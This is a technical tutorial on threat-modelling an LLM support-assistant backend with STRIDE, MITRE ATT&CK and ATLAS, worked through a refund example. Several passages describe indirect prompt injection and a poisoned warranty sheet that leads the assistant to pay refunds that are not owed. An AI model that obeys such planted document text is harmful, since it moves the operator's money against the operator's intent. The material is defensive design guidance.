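# Threat-modelling an LLM backend with STRIDE and MITRE ATT&amp;CK

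## What an LLM backend is, and what STRIDE and ATT&CK do

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes text as input and produces text. On its own it cannot look up an order, recall last week's conversation or pay anyone, so companies that sell LLM products add software that does these things. The LLM backend is the set of server-side components that receive a request, build a prompt (the whole text the model takes as input for one answer), run the model and act on its output.

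A threat model is a structured account of what a system is, what can go wrong with it, what its owners will do about that, and whether they did enough. Several frameworks help security engineers write one. STRIDE, which came out of Microsoft in 1999, lists six kinds of threat. ATT&CK, which the American non-profit MITRE maintains, catalogues what attackers have done to real computer systems. Both predate products built on large language models, and MITRE has since added a separate catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI.

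### One request, from complaint to refund

Suppose a retailer runs a support assistant on its website, as many do. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund.

The message goes first to the gateway, the program that faces the internet. The gateway checks that the customer has logged in, limits how many requests one account can send, and passes the message on to the orchestrator with the account's identity attached. The orchestrator is ordinary code that does much of the work that users credit to the model. It starts a prompt with the retailer's standing instructions, which cover the returns policy, the tone to take, and the tools available, and adds the conversation so far. Then it searches an index of documents for passages about cracked kettles, finds the manufacturer's warranty sheet, and pastes the relevant paragraphs into the prompt. This step, called retrieval,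 lets the model answer from documents that were not in its training data.

The orchestrator sends the finished prompt to the model server, which runs the model. The server loads the model's weights at startup. These are the very large set of numbers, learned in training, that determine what the model does with its input. The retailer downloaded the weights from a publisher rather than training the model itself, and keeps them in its own store.

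The model server returns text, which is often an answer for the customer. Here it is a short structured request that names the refund tool, an order number and an amount. The model has no connection to the payment system, so the orchestrator has to read the request and call the refund tool service, a separate program that holds the payment credentials. The tool service issues the refund and reports success. The orchestrator adds that report to the prompt and runs the model again, and this time the model outputs a sentence telling the customer that the money is on its way. The orchestrator returns the sentence through the gateway and writes a record of the whole exchange to the log store.

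One message has led to two runs of the model, one search and one payment. The prompt for the final run contained words from the retailer, the customer, a kettle manufacturer and the tool service in one continuous string. That mixture makes prompt injection possible. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator did not intend, and it is called indirect when the text arrives in a document or a tool result.

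### The support assistant as a diagram

Engineers have drawn data flow diagrams since the 1970s. These diagrams show a system as external entities (people and organisations that the owner does not control), processes (running programs), data stores, and the flows between them. Threat modellers later added the trust boundary, a line marking where data or requests pass between parts that the owner trusts to different degrees.

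The support assistant has three external entities: the customer, the document suppliers and the model publisher. Its four processes are the gateway, the orchestrator, the model server and the refund tool service. Its three data stores hold the document index, the weights and the logs. Nine flows connect these elements. In the drawing below, a double line marks a flow that crosses a trust boundary.

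```
Customer
  ║ 1
Gateway
  │ 2
Orchestrator
  ├──3── Document index ══7══ Document suppliers
  ╞══4══ Model server ──9── Weights store ══8══ Model publisher
  ╞══5══ Refund tool service
  └──6── Log store
```

| No. | Flow | What passes along it | Trust boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer–gateway | Messages in, answers out | Yes: anyone can open an account |
| 2 | Gateway–orchestrator | Messages with the account's identity; answers | No |
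| 3 | Orchestrator–document index | Search queries; matching passages | No |
| 4 | Orchestrator–model server | Prompts; generated text | Yes: outsiders' words shape the output |
| 5 | Orchestrator–refund tool service | Refund requests; results | Yes: the service can move money |
| 6 | Orchestrator–log store | Records of each exchange | No |
| 7 | Document suppliers–document index | Manuals, product sheets, warranty terms | Yes: outsiders write the documents |
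| 8 | Model publisher–weights store | Files of weights | Yes: another organisation made the files |
| 9 | Weights store–model server | Weights, loaded at start-up | No |

The boundaries on flows 1, 7 and 8 are where the retailer meets the outside world. Flow 5 also crosses a boundary, although the retailer owns the programs on both sides, because the tool service can spend money and the orchestrator handles text from strangers.

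Flow 4 is more debatable. The retailer runs the model server on its own machines and has no special reason to distrust them, but it does have reason to distrust the text that comes back, since a customer's or supplier's words helped determine it. The same reasoning could justify a boundary at flow 3, because the passages that come out of the index are from the same outsiders' documents that went in along flow 7, and storing them has not made them more reliable. Drawing the line at flow 7 places the check at the point of entry, though another team might choose differently.

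The drawing also leaves out the payment system behind the tool service and the staff who administer the machines and read the logs. Any diagram small enough to use will have gaps like these. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement of principles by fifteen practitioners, lists the search for a perfect representation among the habits that hold threat modelling back. It recommends drawing several pictures of the same system because each may reveal different problems.

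### The four questions

The same statement defines threat modelling as "analyzing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy characteristics". A representation can be a drawing, so the work can start before anyone has written code. The team then answers four questions: what it is working on, what can go wrong, what it will do about that, and whether it did a good enough job.

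The wording of the four questions took years to settle. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, dates the drafting to between 2006 and 2014 and gives reasons for nearly every word. "Working on" replaced "building" because a team that asks what it is building feels obliged to analyse the entire system, including parts finished long ago that are expensive to change. If the retailer's developers are adding the refund tool this month, they are working on the tool service and the flows that lead to it, and they can analyse the weights store later.

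The question "What can go wrong?" is deliberately plain so that people who have never heard of STRIDE can answer it. A support manager may know nothing about spoofing but still know that some customers claim refunds for goods they kept. STRIDE and ATT&CK both help answer this question, and ATT&CK also has material for the next one.

The question "What are we going to do about it?" allows for answers other than a fix. Shostack lists four responses to a risk: mitigate it, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it. The retailer could cap the size of automatic refunds, or remove the tool and leave refunds to staff. It could also accept losses on small refunds because preventing them would cost more, or buy insurance. Any of these responses is legitimate if someone has deliberately chosen it.

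The sources differ slightly on the last question. Shostack, one of the manifesto's fifteen authors, prefers "Did we do a good job?" He allows that "good enough" suits organisations just starting out, but objects that it draws attention away from the long term, because nobody can easily say what good enough would be. Over a longer period, a company can check whether penetration tests, bug bounties and incident reports turn up fewer or milder problems. MITRE's guide to threat modelling with ATT&CK uses the same four questions, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Question 4* recommends identifying which design decisions the threat model influenced, or having a team probe the system. The first test is demanding, because even a long list of threats achieves little if it doesn't change a decision.

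### STRIDE

On 1 April 1999, *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) proposed that every product team at Microsoft use one scheme to find security threats while a product was in design. The scheme is called STRIDE, an acronym of the six kinds of threat it covers. The paper appeared in an internal company journal and, according to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*, was not public for more than a decade, though STRIDE itself spread outside Microsoft much sooner.

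Kohnfelder and Garg distinguish three terms that people often use interchangeably. A threat is any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that could have an undesirable effect on the system. A vulnerability is a characteristic of the system that makes the threat possible. An attack is what a malicious intruder does to exploit the vulnerability. One of their examples fits the refund tool well. An eavesdropper records a debit transaction between a customer and a bank, then sends the recording again. The threat is that the bank acts on a repeated message, the vulnerability is that its server does not check whether messages arrive in sequence, and the attack is the act of resending. In their scheme, a team finds threats by studying the design, so it can start before the program is finished. It then looks for the vulnerabilities in the code and closes them. Because a threat need not be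 malicious, the threat model should cover an orchestrator that sends the same refund request twice through a programming error, as well as deliberate theft.

Each of the six threats violates a property that a secure system should have. The table follows *STRIDE chart* (Shostack, 2007), a Microsoft teaching aid, in pairing threats with properties, and takes its examples from that chart and the 1999 paper.

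| Threat | Property violated | Meaning | Example in ordinary software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Impersonating a person or a thing | A web page copies a log-in screen and collects passwords |
| Tampering | Integrity | Modifying data or code | Someone alters a program library on disk, or a packet crossing the network |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Claiming not to have performed an action | A user denies sending an email, and nothing proves otherwise |
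| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Exposing information to someone with no right to see it | A company's customer list appears on a web site |
| Denial of service | Availability | Denying or degrading service to users | A single packet uses up seconds of processor time |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Gaining capabilities without permission | A remote internet user runs commands on a server |

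Repudiation, the least familiar entry, does harm when evidence is missing. If the retailer cannot show who asked for a refund, it cannot settle a dispute about it, whoever is telling the truth. Spoofing includes impersonating a resource as well as impersonating a user, for example with a stolen password. Its 1999 heading was "Spoofing of user identity", but the text beneath already covered both, and the 2007 chart gives a web site and a Windows system file as things an attacker might imitate. The wider sense matters for the support assistant because an attacker can pass off a file of weights as the work of a publisher that never made it.

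The categories overlap, as Kohnfelder and Garg acknowledged. Someone who spoofs a user can then read that user's data, which is information disclosure. Someone who tampers with a security log can then deny what they did, which is repudiation. Since a single weakness can fall under several categories, debating which one is correct is seldom worthwhile.

Shostack wrote that Microsoft used to ask its staff to brainstorm threats from a diagram and found that this worked "a lot better with some structure". This is a practitioner's report from inside one company, without measurements, but it is plausible. STRIDE's list probably helps because people who brainstorm return to the threats they already know, and a list of six categories makes them consider the others.

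Kohnfelder and Garg also listed dangers that software alone could not remove, including physical access to the machines and rogue administrators, against whom they thought very little could protect a system. The retailer's staff, who are missing from the diagram above, pose dangers of this kind. Kohnfelder and Garg accepted that a team might reasonably leave some denial-of-service threats unaddressed, as long as it identified them and gave its reasons.

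### ATT&CK

ATT&CK consists almost entirely of information about attackers, which STRIDE does not include. OffSec, a security training company, dates ATT&CK's development to 2013. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues describe it in *MITRE ATT&CK* (2018) as a knowledge base of adversary behaviour, built on real-world observations, that others can use as a foundation for their own threat models.

ATT&CK describes attacks in terms of tactics, techniques and sub-techniques. A tactic is the attacker's immediate goal at one stage of an attack, which MITRE calls the "why" of a technique. A technique is a way of reaching that goal, and a sub-technique is a more specific version of it. For example, an attacker who wants to get into a network (the tactic Initial Access) may log in with a stolen account (the technique Valid Accounts), such as one for a cloud service (a sub-technique). One technique can serve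 several tactics. A stolen account also helps an attacker stay in the network, and gain higher permissions if it belonged to an administrator.

MITRE keeps separate collections for mobile devices and industrial control systems. The Enterprise collection applies to server-side systems and has 15 tactics.

| Tactic | What the attacker is trying to do |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gather information for planning |
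| Resource Development | Establish resources to support the operation |
| Initial Access | Get into the network |
| Execution | Run malicious code |
| Persistence | Keep a foothold |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain higher-level permissions |
| Stealth | Hide by appearing as normal behaviour |
| Defense Impairment | Break security tools so that defenders cannot see or trust what is happening |
| Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords |
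| Discovery | Work out what the environment contains |
| Lateral Movement | Move through the environment |
| Collection | Gather data that serves the goal |
| Command and Control | Communicate with compromised systems |
| Exfiltration | Steal the data |
| Impact | Manipulate, interrupt or destroy systems and data |

Treating the tactics as a set of goals is safer than treating them as a sequence. The table's order resembles the stages of an attack, but real intruders skip stages, repeat them and take them out of order. Older descriptions list 14 tactics because they predate April 2026, when MITRE split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment.

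The current version of ATT&CK, version 20, was released on 13 October 2026. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the Enterprise collection. The collection also includes records of 178 attacker groups, 842 pieces of software and 57 campaigns, which provide the evidence linking techniques to actual events. Version 20 added several techniques that involve AI and a campaign in which attackers used AI to help breach Mexican government infrastructure, so the boundary between ATT&CK and its AI companion is less clear than it was.

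ATT&CK also links its techniques to two kinds of entry for defenders: mitigations and detection strategies. A mitigation stops a technique from working or makes it less useful. For example, multi-factor authentication limits what an attacker can do with a stolen password. ATT&CK has only 44 mitigations for just over 700 techniques and sub-techniques, so each is general and applies to many of them. A detection strategy is far more specific. It belongs to exactly one technique or sub-technique and, according to MITRE's notes on the data format, usually points to one to three analytics, one for each platform the technique affects. An analytic describes the pattern to look for and points to a type of data, which is linked in turn to the logs that contain it, such as the records of the Linux audit service. Version 20 has 703 detection strategies and 1,770 analytics, or about two and a half analytics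 per strategy.

The retailer can use this chain from technique to log to find gaps in its logs before any attack. If a detection strategy for a technique depends on authentication records and the log store has none, the retailer could not see that technique in use.

ATT&CK also provides a shared vocabulary for describing attacks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used it to describe the activity of accounts it had banned, and mapped 13,873 actions to 482 techniques across all 14 tactics of version 18. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 216 techniques and 475 sub-techniques in that version, so the 482 must include sub-techniques. That is about 70% of the techniques and sub-techniques then in the Enterprise collection. Such a finding would be hard to state, and even harder to compare with anyone else's, without common names for the behaviour.

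### ATLAS

MITRE's ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) catalogues attacks that ATT&CK was not designed to describe, such as studying a model, poisoning its training data or feeding it misleading documents. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* traces the catalogue to the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE built with Microsoft and others in 2020 and relaunched as ATLAS in 2021. Like ATT&CK, ATLAS contains tactics, techniques, sub-techniques and mitigations, and it adds case studies.

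Release 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) contains 16 tactics. Fourteen are cross-referenced to ATT&CK tactics, usually with the same name and a definition adjusted for AI. Lateral Movement, for example, includes moving towards vector databases, which often hold a document index, and AI agents, which commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts. ATLAS does not reflect every change to ATT&CK. It still has a tactic named Defense Evasion, linked to the entry that ATT&CK now calls Stealth, and it has no counterpart to Defense Impairment.

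The remaining two tactics exist only in ATLAS. AI Model Access covers every degree of access to a model, from full knowledge of its internals to indirect use through a product. The support assistant grants the weakest form of access to anyone who opens a chat window, which makes this an unusual goal by ATT&CK's standards. AI Attack Staging covers preparing an attack by training a substitute model to practise on, poisoning the target model, or crafting the data that will mislead it. MITRE notes that attackers can do some of this offline, where defenders have little chance to interfere. The retailer is even more exposed because it uses a publisher's model, which an attacker may also be able to download.

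EC-Council, a certification body, gave totals for ATLAS of 170 techniques, 35 mitigations and 57 case studies in August 2026. The 170 very probably includes sub-techniques, which MITRE's file also labels as techniques, so it should not be compared with ATT&CK's 227. These totals also go out of date quickly. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases, and that one project with industry partners added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques while extending its coverage of language models and agents. The project also produced scripts that let defenders rehearse attacks on their own systems, and one of the first scenarios was prompt injection against a company chatbot.

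### Questions about a design, records of attacks

STRIDE is a way to question a design, while ATT&CK is a record of what attackers have done. Either can produce a list of threats to the support assistant.

For flow 5, between the orchestrator and the refund tool service, a reviewer using STRIDE would ask whether another program could pose as the orchestrator and send refund requests, whether the amount could be changed in transit, and whether the retailer could later prove which customer had asked for the refund. Those questions need answers even if nobody has ever attacked such a tool. However, STRIDE gives all six threat categories equal weight and doesn't distinguish far-fetched threats from ones that happen every week.

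A reviewer who starts from ATT&CK has the opposite difficulty. Its entries are backed by evidence, so the use of stolen accounts, for example, deserves attention because intruders keep doing it. But the catalogue is organised by behaviour and has no entry for a retailer's refund tool. A weakness may seem to fit no technique because nobody has tried to exploit it, because those who did were never caught, or because the victims kept quiet, so the lack of a match is no reason to think the weakness is harmless.

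ATLAS falls between STRIDE and ATT&CK. Each technique in its data file has a maturity label, such as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. As these names suggest, some entries describe attacks that have happened, and others describe attacks that researchers have shown to work or only expect to work. The technology is so young that a catalogue limited to known incidents would omit much that defenders ought to prepare for. But an ATLAS entry alone is weaker evidence of what attackers do than an ATT&CK entry, so a reader has to check the label before relying on the entry.

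STRIDE has kept the same six categories since 1999 because they follow from properties that any secure system needs. MITRE issued new releases of ATT&CK in April, August and October of 2026 because attackers keep changing their methods. A team that wants to use both has to begin with the diagram and the questions, since it needs some idea of what to look for before it can search a catalogue of attacks.

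## From a system diagram to a list of attack techniques

The support assistant's diagram has 19 elements, including its flows. Turning it into a list of attack techniques, and then into something the retailer can act on, takes seven steps.

1. Draw the diagram and mark the trust boundaries.
2. Apply STRIDE to each element.
3. Write each remaining threat as a sentence: who acts, by what means, to what effect.
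4. Attach the ATT&CK or ATLAS techniques that match the means.
5. Score the threat.
6. Choose controls, meaning any measures that prevent, limit, detect or reverse it.
7. Test the controls.

A language model does not change the first step. Shostack's *PHANTOM B Whitepaper* proposes a separate memory aid for threats specific to language models, but it keeps STRIDE for the whole system and the ordinary data flow diagram, which Shostack thinks needs no extension for language models. In practice the steps are less orderly than the list, because writing a threat out in full often shows that something is missing from the diagram.

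### STRIDE per element

Six threats and 19 elements give 114 combinations, many of them meaningless. For instance, a network connection has no privileges to elevate. Engineers at Microsoft worked out which threats apply to each type of element, and practitioners call the result STRIDE per element.

| Element type | Threats that apply | In the support assistant | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | Spoofing, repudiation | 3 entities × 2 | 6 |
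| Process | All six | 4 processes × 6 | 24 |
| Data store | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 3 stores × 3 | 9 |
| Data store that holds logs | Repudiation as well | 1 store × 1 | 1 |
| Data flow | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 9 flows × 3 | 27 |
| **Total** | | | **67** |

The retailer does not run the customer's phone or the manufacturer's office, so it cannot stop tampering there. It does need to know whether someone can pose as a customer, and whether a customer can later deny requesting a refund. Processes get all six STRIDE threats because they run code and hold permissions. Data stores and flows get three because an attacker can change, read or cut off the data they hold or carry. The log store gets a fourth, repudiation, because it holds the evidence that would settle a dispute.

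These assignments are a convention, and some threats end up in unexpected places. For example, a weights file that falsely carries a publisher's name is a case of spoofing, but data stores have no spoofing cell. The threat is therefore listed under the model publisher, whom the attacker is impersonating. Someone who looks only at the weights store will find tampering and may miss the spoofing.

### Pruning the 67 cells

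Each cell is a question that may yield several threats or none. Teams don't need to write 67 separate analyses.

Limiting the scope removes the most cells. Developers adding the refund tool can start with the tool service's six cells and flow 5's three, and leave the other 58 for later.

One control can also cover many cells. Tampering and information disclosure on the nine flows account for 18 of them, and the retailer can address nearly all of these by encrypting its connections and having each end verify the other. The threat model needs only one entry for this. Encryption protects text only in transit, so it does not help if a supplier writes a misleading warranty sheet.

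Some threats also appear more than once because STRIDE's categories overlap. Deleting a refund record from the log store belongs in both the tampering and repudiation cells but needs only one entry.

Assumptions also remove cells, sometimes many, as an early application of STRIDE to an LLM product shows. In June 2023, the security consultant GTKlondike analysed a hypothetical application in *Threat Modeling LLM Applications* for the AI Village, a community of hackers and researchers interested in AI security. The diagram had four elements (outside sources of prompts, the model, server-side functions and private data) and three trust boundaries. GTKlondike applied STRIDE to each boundary, listing strengths and weaknesses on either side, and identified seven vulnerabilities. One of them, that outsiders can steer the model's output, appeared at two boundaries.

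GTKlondike first wrote down the exercise's assumptions, which were to ignore denial of service and to treat ordinary web application flaws as already fixed. For the support assistant, ignoring denial of service would remove 16 cells and leave 51. Leaving it out is reasonable in an introductory exercise but harder to defend for a retailer that pays for every model run.

GTKlondike also left out poisoned training data, partly because the application's model was already complete and partly for lack of a real case outside academic research. A team repeating the exercise now would probably want to reconsider that omission. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that data and model poisoning is on the 2026 list from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance.

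The team should record its reason for striking out any cell. Otherwise, a reviewer a year later cannot tell a threat that the team dismissed from one that nobody thought of.

### Writing the threat as a sentence

"Tampering, document index" is a label. Nobody can score it or test for it, because it could mean a disgruntled employee, a corrupted disk or a careless supplier. A usable entry reads more like this:

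> Someone who has stolen a staff member's password logs in to the document index and changes a kettle manufacturer's warranty sheet, so that the assistant promises and pays refunds the retailer does not owe.

The team will use each part of the sentence later. The actor and their access affect how hard the attack is, the means determine which techniques match, and the effect determines how much harm to expect.

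In STRIDE's terms, the attacker commits spoofing and then tampering. The tampering has a cell among the 67, under the document index, but the spoofing has none because the diagram leaves out the retailer's staff. Including them as an external entity would add two cells, and including the flow between them and the index would add three more, for a total of 72. The team could have spotted the gap in the diagram, but it is much easier to see when describing the attack in a sentence, which has to name who does what.

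The sentence also joins two cells that STRIDE per element treats separately. An attack path is a sequence of techniques that leads across components from the attacker's entry to the harm, and the sentence describes a very short one.

### Six letters, fifteen tactics

The best available table for mapping STRIDE to ATT&CK shows which tactics each STRIDE letter usually leads to. It does not convert each letter into a single tactic.

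| STRIDE threat | Tactics it usually leads to | Example of a technique |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Initial Access, Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Stealth | Valid Accounts |
| Tampering | Impact, Persistence, Initial Access | Data Manipulation |
| Repudiation | Stealth, Defense Impairment | Indicator Removal |
| Information disclosure | Credential Access, Discovery, Collection, Exfiltration | Data from Information Repositories |
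| Denial of service | Impact | Endpoint Denial of Service |
| Elevation of privilege | Privilege Escalation, Execution, Lateral Movement | Exploitation for Privilege Escalation |

STRIDE can't be mapped one-to-one onto ATT&CK because STRIDE sorts threats by the security property they violate, while ATT&CK sorts behaviour by the attacker's immediate goal. *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, Rees's study aid for ATT&CK version 20, lists Valid Accounts under four tactics, but in STRIDE, using someone else's account is always spoofing.

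A single ATT&CK tactic can also span several STRIDE categories. MITRE's Impact tactic includes both Data Manipulation, which violates integrity, and Endpoint Denial of Service, which violates availability. It also includes Financial Theft, which has no corresponding STRIDE category. If a thief gets money out of the refund tool, an analyst using STRIDE has to identify what made the theft possible, such as a stolen account or an altered amount.

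The table omits three tactics. An attacker who reads the retailer's job adverts (Reconnaissance) or rents a server (Resource Development) has not yet violated any security property of the support assistant. In Command and Control, the attacker communicates with machines that are already compromised.

Tables of this kind from before April 2026 need correcting, especially for repudiation, which used to map to Defense Evasion and can now map to Stealth or Defense Impairment. MITRE restricts Stealth to concealment that leaves security controls and monitoring intact. Selectively deleting a few incriminating log entries is therefore Stealth, while switching off the logging is Defense Impairment. The retailer would look for a gap in a log that is still growing in the first case, and for a log that has stopped growing in the second.

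### ATT&CK, ATLAS or both

To choose between ATT&CK and ATLAS for each step of an attack, it helps to ask whether the step would still work if ordinary software replaced the model. A stolen password would still open the document index, so that step belongs to ATT&CK. Poisoning a model's training data requires a model, so that step belongs to ATLAS. Many attack paths will need both. *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* (2025), which applies STRIDE to a data flow diagram of a medical system, argues for analysing conventional, conversational and adversarial threats together because attackers can combine them in a single campaign.

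The test no longer settles every case, because ATT&CK and ATLAS now both cover prompt injection. Version 20 of ATT&CK added Direct Prompt Injection (T1699) and Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698), which Rees lists under Execution. Recording both frameworks' identifiers is sensible, because analysts who monitor logs tend to work with ATT&CK's numbers, while ATLAS has mitigations and case studies written for AI systems.

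Shostack + Friends' *Strategy for threat modeling AI* describes ATLAS as the better fit for organisations that operate a model somebody else trained or call one over the internet, and a risk analysis from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning as the better fit for those that train one. The retailer operates a downloaded model, so ATLAS suits it. A team that starts from a named risk instead of a diagram can use OWASP's 2026 list as a shortcut, because OWASP has mapped its ten risks to both ATT&CK and ATLAS.

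### Techniques for the altered warranty sheet

The attack on the warranty sheet has two steps, and both would work without a language model. The first step matches Valid Accounts (T1078), or its sub-technique Cloud Accounts (T1078.004) if the index runs on a cloud service. MITRE's *Valid Accounts* (2017) lists dozens of groups and campaigns that have used this technique, including the Carbanak group, which used bank employees' credentials to send itself millions of dollars. In the recent breach of Mexican government infrastructure, the attacker had an AI agent, Claude Code, log in with stolen credentials.

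The second step matches Stored Data Manipulation (T1565.001), a sub-technique of Data Manipulation. MITRE's *Data Manipulation* (2020) gives only three examples. In the closest one, the group APT38 altered database records of transactions on SWIFT, the network banks use for international payments. MITRE adds that an attacker would probably need special expertise, and perhaps specialised software, to manipulate data in a complex system to the desired effect.

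That caveat is sound for interbank payments but is little reassurance to the retailer. A warranty sheet is written in ordinary English and the orchestrator pastes its text into the prompt, so anyone who can write plausibly about a kettle has the expertise the attack requires. Few cases have been recorded, probably because companies only recently began to let software act on such documents, so the retailer should not take the small number as a sign that the attack is difficult.

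In this version the attacker changes a fact. If the attacker instead added an instruction for the model, the entry would also need to list Indirect Prompt Injection and its ATLAS counterpart. Outsiders can plant such documents without stealing a password.

Technique identifiers need an ATT&CK version number next to them because they can change between releases. Disable or Modify Tools, a technique for switching off security software, was T1562.001 before the April 2026 reorganisation and is now T1685. Without a version number, the old identifier will confuse anyone who looks it up.

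### Scoring by likelihood and impact

The usual score is likelihood multiplied by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. The team might rate the altered sheet 3 for likelihood and 4 for impact, for a score of 12. The method is quick and prompts discussion, but the ratings are only ranks, so multiplying them is unreliable. A weekly nuisance (5 × 1) gets the same score as a disaster nobody expects (1 × 5), even though the two need different responses.

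Actual quantities work better when the team can estimate them. Suppose the retailer expects this attack once in five years, at a cost of £40,000. The expected loss is 0.2 × £40,000, or £8,000 a year. A control that reliably stops the attack for £2,000 a year would be worth buying even if the loss estimate were three times too high.

The difficulty is finding a basis for the 0.2. Shostack + Friends are scathing about guidance that tells readers to estimate the likelihood of an attack, because the readers may know no more about it than whoever wrote the guidance. The criticism is fair, but it applies more to some estimates here than to others. The retailer may have records of how often its staff lose passwords, but it almost certainly has none of how often intruders rewrite warranty sheets.

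### Scoring with CVSS

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) avoids that problem because its base score leaves out how often anyone will try. It combines the ease of an attack with the damage, on a scale from 0 to 10. Version 3.1 uses a formula that a reader can follow by hand (version 4.0 relies on a lookup table instead). When the damage stays within the component under attack, the calculation is:

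```
Impact         = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]
Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
Base score     = Impact + Exploitability,
                 rounded up to one decimal place, at most 10
```

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high one. The other four describe the attack: where the attacker can launch it from (AV), how complex it is (AC), what privileges it requires (PR) and whether it needs another user to act (UI). Conditions that make the attack easier have higher values.

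The altered sheet causes a high loss of integrity and no other loss, so Impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.60. The attacker works over the network (0.85), the attack is simple (0.77), and no other user has to take part (0.85), so the only value still to set is the one for the privileges the attacker needs.

| What the attacker needs | PR | Base score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| An administrator's account | 0.27 | 4.9 | Medium |
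| An ordinary staff account | 0.62 | 6.5 | Medium |
| No account | 0.85 | 7.5 | High |

The score is 6.5 when the attack requires a stolen staff password. If the index accepted changes from anyone who could reach it, the same alteration to the same sheet would score 7.5 and move up a band. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 198 works on attacks and defences, gives each threat a severity level. It also examines which threats apply to different uses of a model, such as chatbots and agents, and to design choices such as where prompts come from and what resources the system can reach. A severity rating copied from a published list may therefore not fit a team's own system, because the rating depends partly on the design it was made for.

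The score is less precise than its decimal place suggests. One scorer could reasonably argue that the attack needs another user, since nothing happens until a customer asks about a kettle, and that would lower the score from 6.5 to 5.7. Another could reasonably argue that the damage spreads beyond the index, because the money leaves through the refund tool. CVSS has a separate formula for that case, which gives 7.7. CVSS was designed for flaws in particular pieces of software and fits threats to a whole design only loosely, so its scores are better for sorting threats into rough groups than for ranking them one by one.

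### Scoring by how often attackers use a technique

A third approach uses records of attacks. *ISADM* (Hasan, Shajeeb and colleagues, 2025) combines STRIDE, ATT&CK and D3FEND (MITRE's catalogue of countermeasures) into one procedure for financial technology companies. An analyst applies STRIDE to the elements of a data flow diagram, attaches ATT&CK techniques to them, and scores the techniques by how often attackers use them, with extra weight for intelligence about the financial sector. The analyst then links each technique to a D3FEND countermeasure. An auditor can use the resulting matrix to trace any countermeasure back to the part of the system it protects.

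Mapping between the frameworks takes judgement. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that one technique may fit several STRIDE categories, and that some techniques have no direct countermeasure in D3FEND. In those cases the analyst picks the closest match.

They tested the method on case studies of real incidents in the financial sector and report that it reproduced the actual attack patterns and ranked them for defence. This shows that the parts of the method work together. It is weaker evidence that the method finds threats in advance, because the incidents were already known and ATT&CK is compiled from past attacks.

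Frequency scoring can rank serious threats to an LLM backend too low. It would rightly put Valid Accounts near the top of the retailer's list, but Stored Data Manipulation, with three recorded examples, would rank far lower, even though that is the step that costs the retailer money. Indirect Prompt Injection entered ATT&CK only in October 2026, so there has been little time to record examples of it. Frequency is a good guide to attacks on systems that have existed for decades, but for newer components the team has to rely on impact and ease of attack. Hasan and colleagues do not present their scores as a complete measure of risk, and suggest using them as input to methods that also consider impact.

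### Choosing controls and testing them

MITRE's entries for the two techniques list several controls, and the sentence describing the threat helps to decide which are useful. For Valid Accounts, they include three that make a stolen password less valuable: multi-factor authentication, blocking logins from devices that do not meet company rules, and removing unneeded accounts.

For Stored Data Manipulation, MITRE suggests encrypting the data, keeping backups on a separate system and restricting permissions. Encryption would achieve little here, because the index decrypts its documents for anyone logged in as staff, including the attacker. Restricting permissions would help much more, since most support staff need to read warranty sheets and very few need to edit them. Backups would let the retailer restore the original sheet, but they would not prevent the attack.

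The suggested detection has a similar gap. One of MITRE's analytics flags unexpected programs that change stored data, such as a program other than the database altering the database's files. An attacker who logs in and edits the index through its normal editing page would not trigger it. The retailer would do better to compare its sheets with the manufacturers' copies every night, a check too specific to appear in a general catalogue.

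Larger organisations often choose controls from SP 800-53, a catalogue published by the US standards agency NIST. Open Security Architecture's *MITRE ATT&CK and SP 800-53* uses a mapping from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense to match at least one control to 466 of the 706 techniques and sub-techniques in ATT&CK version 20. The Center judged that no control applied to another 96. The remaining 144 are missing because the mapping is based on version 16.1. They must include the two prompt injection techniques, which are new in version 20, so the mapping doesn't help with the threats most specific to a language model.

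The test also follows from the sentence. The retailer gives a tester an ordinary staff password and a copy of the system, and asks them to change one warranty sheet. If the login fails without a second factor, the first control works. If the tester gets in another way, the team records whether the account could edit the sheet, whether anyone received an alert, and how long the assistant kept quoting the false terms. If it quoted them for a week, the impact estimate has to include a week of refunds the retailer didn't owe, and the team has to score the threat again.

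## Gateway, accounts and logs

If the retailer has set everything up correctly, the gateway is the only part of the support assistant that a stranger on the internet can reach. For each message, the gateway must determine who sent it, whose data it may access, how much of the sender's quota remains, and which machine will handle it.

Authentication establishes who sent a message. When a customer logs in, the gateway issues a session token (a temporary string that stands in for the password), and the browser sends it with every message. Programs usually authenticate with an API key, a long string that works for anyone who has it.

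Tenant separation keeps each customer's data separate from other customers' data. It works only if the components behind the gateway use the account identity that the gateway attaches to each message. When the orchestrator looks up an order, it has to filter by that verified account and ignore any name or account number in the message. It also has to record which account each saved reply belongs to and reuse the reply only for that account. Otherwise, the next customer to ask "Where is my order?" may receive a stranger's address, which is information disclosure even though nobody attacked the system.

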